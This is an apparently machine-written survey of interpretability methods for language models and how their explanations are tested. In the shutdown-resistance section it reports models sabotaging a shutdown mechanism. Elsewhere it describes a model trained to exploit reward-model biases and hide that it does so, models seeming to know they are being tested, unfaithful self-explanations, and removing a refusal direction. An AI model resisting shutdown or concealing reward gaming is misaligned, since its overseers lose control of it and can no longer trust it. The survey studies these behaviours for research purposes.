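When researchers explain a network in words, they test only the few explanations that a person or a language model proposes. A sentence can express almost any explanation of what a network does, which makes words less restrictive than scores, directions or circuits, but nobody searches through all the possible sentences. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10⁸⁰ strings of just 20 words. In practice, the hypothesis space contains only the candidates that somebody has thought of, and it leaves out the unconceived alternatives that worry philosophers of science.

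### Translating activations into text

One way to get candidates is to train a language model to write them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a tool that puts an activation into words and then tries to rebuild the activation from those words. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study:

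1. The verbalizer receives one list of activations, h, in place of a word in its prompt. It writes an explanation z, usually four or five short passages.
2. The reconstructor reads only z and outputs a new list of activations, ĥ.
3. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for text that leads to a better reconstruction.

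The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 − (average error) / (average error from always guessing the mean activation). NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In some early runs the text became garbled while the score kept rising. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model reading a given passage would be thinking about. This means an NLA's candidates start out as one model's guesses about what goes on inside another, and the researchers concede that the summaries introduce unknown biases. During later training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its starting style.

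Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Claude Opus 4.6 completed the couplet with "rabbit". The NLA's explanation of the model's activations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. This made the model rhyme with "mouse" or "house" instead, though only about half the time. But the same explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt.

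### What the reconstruction checks

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation. A false description can do that too, just as "the woman in the red coat" may pick out the right person in a crowd even if her coat is orange.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this by using the reconstructor as a judge. Explanations of the right activation beat explanations of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but they beat versions that differed by one false claim only 60.2% of the time. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, that result is hard to distinguish from guessing. The experiment treated the verbalizer's own text as true, so any errors in that text would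 add noise to the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a weak signal in the same direction, since deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones. They advise users to look for themes that recur across several words of a text and to confirm them by other methods.

Another worry is that these tools only restate the prompt. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two earlier tools on questions such as which currency a country uses. For Llama 3.1 8B, the better tool answered 64% of questions correctly from activations, and the same model answered 64% correctly from the text alone. When the describing model had learned facts that the target model hadn't, it often used them in its answers.

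NLA descriptions are sometimes more useful to a model than the text itself. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to infer a writer's native language or age group, or the period of a book. For almost every wording of the question, it did better with NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the text. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did far better from the text alone. The researchers also made the descriptions more accurate by adding a short final phase of training that rewarded true claims about the text and penalized false ones. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

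That reward covers only claims that a judge can check against the text, and claims about the model's beliefs are harder to check. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that on 26% of problems in a well-known coding benchmark, the explanations suggest that Claude knows it is being tested, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Making test prompts more realistic tended to lower such figures. Šekrst and Geld reply that the activations might instead encode that a prompt looks artificial, which would produce the same pattern.

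### Scoring explanations by what they predict

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, evaluate explanations by whether they help someone predict what the model would do if the prompt were different. Their pipeline, CHIVE, generates the test cases:

1. It runs a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behavior.
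3. An Opus agent runs about 10 to 15 experiments. Each one edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and measures how often the behavior now occurs.
4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the pipeline discards poorly supported ones.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random number by the first input, rounds down and adds the second. The call randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11, but 26 of 30 responses gave the range as 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30. Removing the surrounding code made almost no difference, which ruled out another candidate explanation.

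Each experiment becomes a claim that a certain edit changes how often the behavior occurs. A claim counts as true if the edit moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if the change was at most 15, so the labels don't depend on anyone's opinion of the explanation.

The researchers then asked a second model to estimate the probability that each claim was true. In the baseline condition, it had only the conversation and the proposed edit. In the other conditions, it could also use an NLA, an SAE with automatic labels, or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations). The table gives the AUROC for 1,294 claims about Gemma; guessing would give 0.5.

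| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With SAE | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any of the three models, and two of the tools made Gemini considerably worse. The result was the same when Qwen3-8B was the target, with or without written reasoning, and with different numbers of tool calls.

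The predictors did use the tools' output. With the NLA, Opus's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect but fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had one. The explanations usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behavior, but only 3 of 479 true claims came with an explicit statement that one caused the other. In one case, Gemma had to fill in the name of a channel on the streaming site Twitch and chose "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA described Gemma as listing famous streamers, and xQc is one, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would not change Gemma's choice.

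This is good evidence against using these tools to choose between explanations of ordinary behavior when the conversation is available, but it is weaker evidence about other uses. The test allowed tools only to read activations, since an intervention would come close to running the experiment. An Opus agent also came up with every claim while looking at prompts and responses, so a tool would get no credit for revealing a cause the agent had never considered.

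### The first three guesses

Defenders of activation-to-text tools often say that the tools are mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers can then test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues took the four debugging cases published with the NLA method and described each behavior without its cause. They then asked two Claude models trained before the NLA paper appeared for their five best hypotheses, repeating the request ten times per model and case.

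| Behavior and the cause found with the NLA | Opus 4.1: first guess / first three | Opus 4.5: first guess / first three |
|---|---|---|
| Answers an English prompt in Russian, because of training data with translated prompts and untranslated replies | 9 / 10 | 3 / 6 |
| Ignores a faulty calculator, because it had already worked out the answer | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| Completes a rhyming couplet, having planned the rhyme in advance | 2 / 8 | 7 / 10 |
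| Keeps repeating an answer that its own reasoning contradicts, because it had memorized a wrong label | 10 / 10 | 6 / 10 |

The tool's hypothesis was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of the samples for every model and case. So a researcher could probably have listed these causes without looking inside the network. In the memorized-label case, the researchers had suspected the cause before they used the NLA.

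But a list of five guesses doesn't indicate which one is right, and the NLA may have led researchers to the right one sooner. In the Russian case, the explanations showed the model treating the user as a Russian speaker well before it replied in Russian, which led the researchers to look for the faulty training data. There are also only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers. Other researchers had published the finding about rhymes in 2025, so at least one of the Claude models may have reproduced it from training data.

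Karvonen and colleagues expect that a frontier model can nearly always produce an approximately correct hypothesis within 10 to 100 guesses. If so, the hard part is choosing between the guesses. Their agent's experiments cost about a dollar in API fees per behavior, so testing 100 guesses would be affordable when editing the prompt is enough to test them. Prompt edits wouldn't be enough to test a cause in the training data, such as the untranslated replies.

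### Why models resist shutdown

Choosing between candidates is harder when the candidates are motives. In 2025 the AI safety group Palisade Research reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism. In its tests, a model worked through a series of math problems, requesting each one with a command. Partway through, the model received a message that its next request would shut the machine down. OpenAI's o3 often interfered with the mechanism, sometimes even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. Many readers saw this as a sign of self-preservation.

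Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a version of the experiment that ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each set of conditions. The researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was to request the next problem.

| What the model was told | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
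| Allowing shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and it will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| To shut down only after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

In the last three conditions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all of their 500 runs each.

Gemini's written reasoning supported the same conclusion. In every run where the model was told to comply and didn't, its reasoning mentioned needing to finish the task or save its progress. In 89% of these runs, the reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. The researchers concluded that the model was uncertain which instruction took priority, and that this environment provides little evidence for a survival drive.

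The results rule out a survival drive strong enough to override clear instructions in this setting. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate is probably below about 0.3%. The researchers acknowledge that a weak drive that gives way to any clear instruction would fit the whole table. The rise from 84% to 100% is also hard to attribute to a single cause, because the new prompt made two changes. One was telling Gemini to keep requesting problems, since it had sometimes tried to comply by doing nothing, which counted as a failure. The last condition is the most informative, because a model with only a drive to finish its task has no reason to resist once it has finished, while a model with a survival drive still does.

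A member of Palisade's team replied that the group had never attributed the behavior to a survival drive, and agreed that much of it comes from something like a drive to complete tasks. The team member added that the instruction about precedence hadn't eliminated resistance in every model Palisade tested. They also argued that, with so many possible prompts, someone can always find one that removes a particular behavior, so readers need to know how hard each side searched. Palisade got its first result on roughly its second attempt.

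Whether "ambiguous instructions" is a rival explanation at all is still disputed. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that a model that avoids shutdown in order to finish a task is doing what AI safety researchers have long predicted, because staying switched on helps with almost any goal. Clear instructions may outweigh this reasoning without removing it. A co-author of the post replied that wanting to finish one particular task explains all the data without a general tendency to stay switched on, though such a tendency may exist. This seems right about the experiment, but the commenter is concerned about future models that pursue longer tasks, which the experiment doesn't test.

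Later studies have not always considered several motives. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether an AI's final decision comes from a "self-preservation instinct". The judge can only answer yes or no, so it can't answer that the AI wanted to finish its task. By contrast, University of California researchers who found models acting to save other models from shutdown suggest several causes, including imitation of human loyalty and a general aversion to harming other agents (Fortune, 2026). *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) counts choices to keep running as shutdown avoidance but cautions that these choices don't demonstrate a motive.

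### The model's own account

Google DeepMind's researchers got their hypothesis from what Gemini wrote while reasoning, and then tested it. The test matters because models often misstate their reasons. For example, one small model invented explanations for edits to its own weights. Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. When *Phineas and Ferb* was first on the list, the model chose it in all 30 responses, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the show to last place, the model chose it in 4 of 30.

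Most research on this uses planted hints. A question about who was wrong in a quarrel might include the user's remark "I'm pretty sure the poster is not the asshole", and researchers check whether removing the remark changes the model's verdict. When Qwen3-8B was asked to explain verdicts that the remark had changed, it cited the remark only 1% of the time. When Opus 4.8 was asked to explain Qwen's verdicts, it cited the user's opinion every time, including in all 150 cases where the opinion had made no difference. Its explanations are plausible, but they don't help identify which verdicts the opinion changed.

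Training helps with narrower questions. After training on tens of thousands of CHIVE claims, Qwen3-8B and a Qwen model with 397 billion weights predicted the effects of edits on their own behavior about as well as Opus 4.8 did. But this doesn't seem to involve looking inward. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B, predicted Qwen's behavior just as well as Qwen did, and the same held with the roles reversed. (An earlier study of the same two models found an advantage for self-prediction on planted hints.)

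Training models to explain themselves in their own words worked less well. The larger model's accuracy at reporting whether a hint had influenced it rose from 59% to 68%, while the smaller one didn't improve. On ordinary behavior, the trained explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because they were specific, confidently worded and often wrong. Karvonen and colleagues also cite a more favorable 2026 study by Mayne and others, in which models' explanations helped predict how they would classify tabular data, a task with far fewer possible causes to name.

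### Can AI investigators find causes nobody proposed?

The argument for open-ended search by AI agents is that a study with a planted hint can show only whether that hint mattered. CHIVE starts without a list of causes and has found some that few people would have thought to test. Gemma turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the phrase was "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy. Gemma also invented a story of secret philanthropy when asked to write about a television star who "Gave The Crew More Than Expected", but not when "Fans" replaced "Crew".

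These examples show that agents can find causes nobody had specified in advance, but not that people would have missed those causes, because nobody asked people to guess first. The search is also limited, because the agent learns what counts as unexpected from examples the researchers chose, and the final dataset leaves out behavior whose cause the agent could describe only vaguely.

A better test uses a model whose behavior has a cause the investigator doesn't know. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about an invented Oxford study of biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. An AI auditor had to find the common cause of these behaviors. Without access to the training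 data, auditors with an NLA succeeded 12 to 15% of the time, according to Anthropic, compared with less than 3% for auditors without one.

This is the best evidence that an activation-to-text tool can supply a candidate the investigator lacks, but the result may not hold for ordinary behavior. The researchers built the NLA from the altered model, so the NLA had already absorbed the documents. Karvonen and colleagues add that planted motives tend to show up in activations as content unrelated to the prompt, which makes them easy to spot. The cause of ordinary behavior, by contrast, is usually something in the prompt.

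The auditors' expectations also affected what they found. Those who could search only the early training data, which contained the invented study, often found it almost immediately. Those who could search all the training data did worse because they assumed the problem came from the later stages and mostly looked there.

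## Tests that reveal when the hypothesis space made the answer

A researcher who has found an explanation still needs to know how much of it came from the network and how much from the search. Several tests help, but each misses some kinds of error.

### Null models

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts, a standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict what was in the photographs. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for their number. If a scan covers 50,000 places and each has a 0.1% chance of passing the test by luck, about 50 will pass.

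A dead salmon is a good control because everyone knows that it isn't judging emotions. For neural networks, the equivalent is a null model, usually a copy with random weights. The randomized BERT described earlier, on which a probe for sentiment beat guessing, plays this role. To find out whether training matters, a researcher has to compare the trained network with random ones:

1. Choose a score, such as a probe's accuracy on new sentences, and compute it for the trained network.
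2. Make B copies of the network, each with its own random weights.
3. Run the whole method on every copy, including any search. Someone who reports the best of 12 layers in the trained network must also take the best of 12 in each copy.
4. Count the copies that score at least as high as the trained network, and compute

p = (1 + number of such copies) / (B + 1).

Suppose training made no difference to the score. With 20 copies, there are 21 networks, and each is equally likely to come first. The trained network comes first with probability 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 copies are enough for p below 0.05. But if one copy matches the trained network, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095. With 100 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.0099.

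The researchers applied this test to BERT, comparing it with 100 random copies. Probes for sentiment did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained network, but they didn't do significantly better than probes on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain part-of-speech information, since much of it is already present in the numbers that encode each word and survives a pass through random layers.

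The choice of null model matters too. In a test on Pythia-160m, the researchers kept the trained word encodings and randomized only the layers above them. A linear readout of the encodings explained about 45% of the variation in places' latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was significant by the end of the network. The model therefore learns some geography in its layers, but a comparison with guessing would have greatly exaggerated how much. Shuffled labels, partly trained networks and the partly random SAEs described earlier can also serve as null models.

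Passing the test shows that an explanation's score depends on training, but not that the explanation is unique. Ten contradictory algorithms for carrying in addition fitted Llama-3.1-8B well. If all ten fitted randomized copies of the model badly, all ten would pass, because the test doesn't compare the explanations with one another.

### Residual error and rival hypothesis spaces

Researchers can compare explanations by measuring their errors on the same queries. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) did this for a handwritten-digit recognition network with a 512-unit layer. One kind of explanation kept only the units whose activations varied most, and another merged units using learned linear maps.

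Asiaee took pairs of images and, with a fixed probability, replaced the value of each unit in the smaller network with its value from the other image. The matching swap in the original network should then lead to the same answer. The table gives the share of cases in which it did.

| Units left | Chance of swapping each unit | Most variable units | Merged units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 10% | 63.3% | 92.9% |
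| 256 | 10% | 99.0% | 98.4% |
| 64 | 50% | 36.4% | 46.2% |
| 256 | 50% | 68.9% | 55.9% |

With 64 units, merging worked much better than taking subsets, so a researcher who considered only subsets would have missed a better explanation of that size. With 256 units, subsets did at least as well. The residual error also depended heavily on the queries. An explanation that was wrong 1% of the time under mild swaps was wrong 31% of the time under severe ones.

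Hu and colleagues recommend similar comparisons between levels of description, such as single neurons and groups of neurons. These comparisons can reveal misspecification, but only if they include a better hypothesis space. They can also favor a space flexible enough to fit anything, so they don't replace null models.

If several explanations do about equally well, the researcher should report all of them. Asiaee tested five IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, with 3 to 13 attention heads, by patching each circuit's activations from a normal prompt into a corrupted one. On average, the circuits restored 95.9 to 97.2% of the lost logit gap, with a margin of error of about half a percentage point over 2,000 runs. All five therefore meet a 95% threshold, and their scores give no reason to call one of them the mechanism.

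Asiaee capped the score at 100% for each prompt, so a patch that pushes the output well past its normal value would look perfect. A list of surviving explanations also leaves out any that nobody tested.

### New inputs and new interventions

Explanations that make the same predictions on the existing data may make different predictions on new inputs. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a model that translates English into Spanish, where the word for "doctor" has masculine and feminine forms. In the data used to study the model, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form could then be responding to "doctor" or to "male". If it responds to "doctor", the model is inferring gender from profession, which may be an unwanted bias. If it responds to "male", the model is only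 expressing information from the sentence. Sentences about female doctors and male nurses would distinguish the two explanations.

Testing on new inputs doesn't expose every error. For example, the "parasite" direction that made a review's topic control its verdict also worked on new nouns and adjectives. A different intervention may be more informative. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches, which stop singing properly as soon as experimenters silence a certain brain region, but recover after permanent damage to it. The recovery suggests that the region isn't essential for song. The sudden silencing had also disrupted other circuits that receive signals from the region.

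The test is most convincing when the researcher writes down the prediction first and chooses a case where rival explanations predict different results. Scoring verbal explanations by the effects of prompt edits works on the same principle. However, some rival explanations may predict different results only in cases nobody has thought of.

### Planted mechanisms and tests of circuits

Researchers can check a method directly if they already know how a network works. The Tracr compiler turns short programs into transformers, so the correct circuit is known in advance. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes several benchmarks of this kind, including InterpBench, whose networks are more realistic. According to the paper, these benchmarks mostly test whether a method can locate a circuit, and much less often whether it can explain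 what the circuit's parts do.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, used two Tracr networks to check a set of statistical tests for circuits. They then applied the tests to four circuits that other researchers had found in trained transformers. The three strictest tests were:

- Equivalence. The circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the prompts, within 10 percentage points.
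- Independence. After ablation of the circuit, the remaining network's scores should be unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality. Removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing most connections from random paths that the researchers add to it.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Both pass | Both pass | Both pass |
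| Copying a repeated sequence | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Argument names in code documentation | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| IOI | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Choosing a later year | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The IOI circuit stayed about as faithful after the researchers removed 20% of its connections, and the circuit for later years did too after they removed about half. But no circuit was just a random part of its network. The IOI circuit, for example, matched the full model's behavior better than most random subnetworks that contained 90% of the model's connections.

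A circuit can easily outperform random subnetworks because they rarely keep every connection a task needs. If a task needs 50 particular connections and a random subnetwork has a 90% chance of keeping each one, it will keep all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. Random subnetworks also aren't chosen by a search, so comparing a circuit with them doesn't show whether the search could have found an equally good circuit by chance. Testing that requires running the same search on a null model.

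Another weakness of the equivalence and independence tests is that a bad circuit can pass when there is too little data, because a circuit passes unless the data show a failure. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. They also found that ablation damage is an unreliable guide. For IOI, replacing all of the model's signals with those from a contrast prompt did less damage than replacing only the circuit's signals.

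Testing a method on a network with a planted mechanism is the best way to catch wrong answers, because there is a right answer to compare with. Passing the test is weaker evidence that the method works on trained networks, since compiled networks are tidier.

### What finite experiments can certify

Even if a claim is true, it may take too many experiments to establish. He and colleagues calculated the minimum. Let α be the acceptable chance of asserting a false claim, and let D\* be the average evidence per experiment, under the best choice of experiments, that separates the network from the most similar one for which the claim is false. A procedure that is sure to establish the claim eventually needs an average of at least

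ln(1/α) / D\*

experiments. For a claim about how often a patch succeeds, D\* is the same Kullback–Leibler divergence as for the coins. Suppose that the claim is "these heads change the answer more than 90% of the time" and α is 5%. If the true rate is 95%, D\* is 0.0167 and the minimum is about 180 patches. If the true rate is 91%, the minimum is about 5,200.

If D\* is zero, no amount of data can distinguish the candidate explanations. Researchers built two small networks, one with feedback loops and one that passes signals along a chain. When an experimenter sets the input and reads the output two steps later, both networks give the same output for every input, so no number of such trials can distinguish them. If the experimenter also records one internal unit, about 17 trials give odds of 20 to 1 favoring one network over the other.

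A researcher can show that some set of three heads is enough by finding one that works, but showing that no smaller set is enough requires ruling out every individual head and every pair. In language models, this took about 1,000 patches for the individual heads and 100,000 to 300,000 for the pairs.

He and colleagues tested their theory on seven language models with up to 7.6 billion weights. They registered each claim, and the number of patches they expected to need, before testing it on new prompts. Of 223 claims that some small set of heads is enough, they certified 220, using between 32 and about 45,000 patches each. The number of patches fell within the predicted range for 89% of them. All the certified sets also passed a check on a separate sample of prompts.

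In five models that refused 65 to 91% of harmful requests, removing one direction from the activations cut the refusal rate to at most 1.4%. He et al. conclude that the refusals "depend on one direction". The evidence is strong that removing this direction stops the refusals, but removing a different one might stop them too. Asiaee says similar methods reliably estimate a score but can't establish that the score measures the mechanism.

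### One claim through all the tests

One claim is that GPT-2 small solves IOI with three attention heads, the smallest set that He and colleagues found sufficient to switch its answer.

The claim should easily beat a null model, but this is a weak test because a copy with random weights can't do the task. Suppose the copy picks between the two names at random. There are about 470 sets of up to three heads among the 14 candidates, and the best of them would reach only about 53% on 2,048 prompts by luck. The three real heads succeed more than 90% of the time.

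The residual error is below 10% for sentences built from 12 templates and 149 names. Testing less uniform sentences would help show whether the result holds for new inputs. A new intervention already weakens the claim, because when researchers ablate name-mover heads, backup heads take over. The three heads probably include name-movers, and if so, the model can partly do without them.

A different hypothesis space provides rival explanations. Chen and colleagues found two circuits, each with more than 1,000 connections, that each do the task when all connections outside the circuit are switched off. This finding addresses a different question, so it doesn't refute the claim about three heads, but both results belong in a report of which explanations survive testing.

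To check their procedure against known answers, He and colleagues used recurrent networks small enough to test every possible set of units. The procedure produced a false claim in at most 1.4% of simulated trials, below the 5% they allowed. This shows that the procedure rarely certifies a false success rate, but not that it recovers a planted algorithm.

These tests support the narrower claim that, on prompts of this kind, replacing the outputs of these three heads at the last word is enough to change the answer more than 90% of the time, and that no single head or pair is enough. They don't establish what these heads compute or that the model normally relies on them alone.

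### When candidates tie

Sometimes several explanations survive and contradict one another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, mention two research teams who gave incompatible accounts of how the same model performs an algorithmic task. They propose to decide such cases by explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Examples are accuracy, success on new data, and the ability to explain several results with the same parts. Another is being "hard to vary", which means that no small change to the explanation would improve

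log(accuracy) − complexity.

They consider simplicity one of the most important virtues, but warn that different measures of it can disagree. Suppose one SAE describes an activation with 20 latents from a dictionary of a million, and another uses 30 latents from a dictionary of a thousand. The first description has fewer parts. But it takes about 20 bits to pick one latent out of a million and about 10 to pick one out of a thousand, so naming the active latents takes about 400 bits for the first and 300 for the second.

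Some researchers see promise in compact proofs, a method that uses an explanation of a network to prove that its accuracy is at least a certain figure. Running the network on every input gives the exact figure but requires a very long proof. A good explanation makes a much shorter proof possible without lowering the guaranteed accuracy much. In 2025, nobody knew how to get useful guarantees this way for much larger models.

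The strongest objection to relying on explanatory virtues such as simplicity is that a network can contain real duplicates. In the small network with two identical pathways, a preference for small circuits ruled out the correct answer. Simplicity is a good guide only if the network is simple in the relevant way, and training doesn't guarantee that.

Realists hold that there is a fact about which explanation is right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a network that generalizes must have learned some structure, and that this structure is itself an explanation of the network's behavior. Other explanations are faithful to the extent that they match it step by step, so two algorithms with the same outputs can differ in faithfulness if their intermediate results differ.

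This gives researchers a clear goal, but it doesn't break a tie between explanations unless they can observe the intermediate steps. To do that, they need an alignment map that specifies which activations correspond to a step such as "find the repeated name". A flexible enough map can match even a random network to an algorithm, so a match alone doesn't break the tie.

Pragmatists would choose the explanation that works best for a given purpose, such as predicting failures or changing the model's behavior. If two explanations work equally well, pragmatists would see no need to choose between them. This seems reasonable for an engineer who can test every change before using it. It is riskier for an auditor, because explanations that are equally useful today may predict different behavior in situations that nobody can test in advance.

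Tests of usefulness also need a baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is sympathetic to pragmatism, but warns that a benchmark of practical use can reward a meaningless explanation if the benchmark lacks a null model and a margin of error. For example, GPT-5.5 predicted the effects of prompt edits fairly well with descriptions of the target model's activations, but it did no worse with only the conversation.
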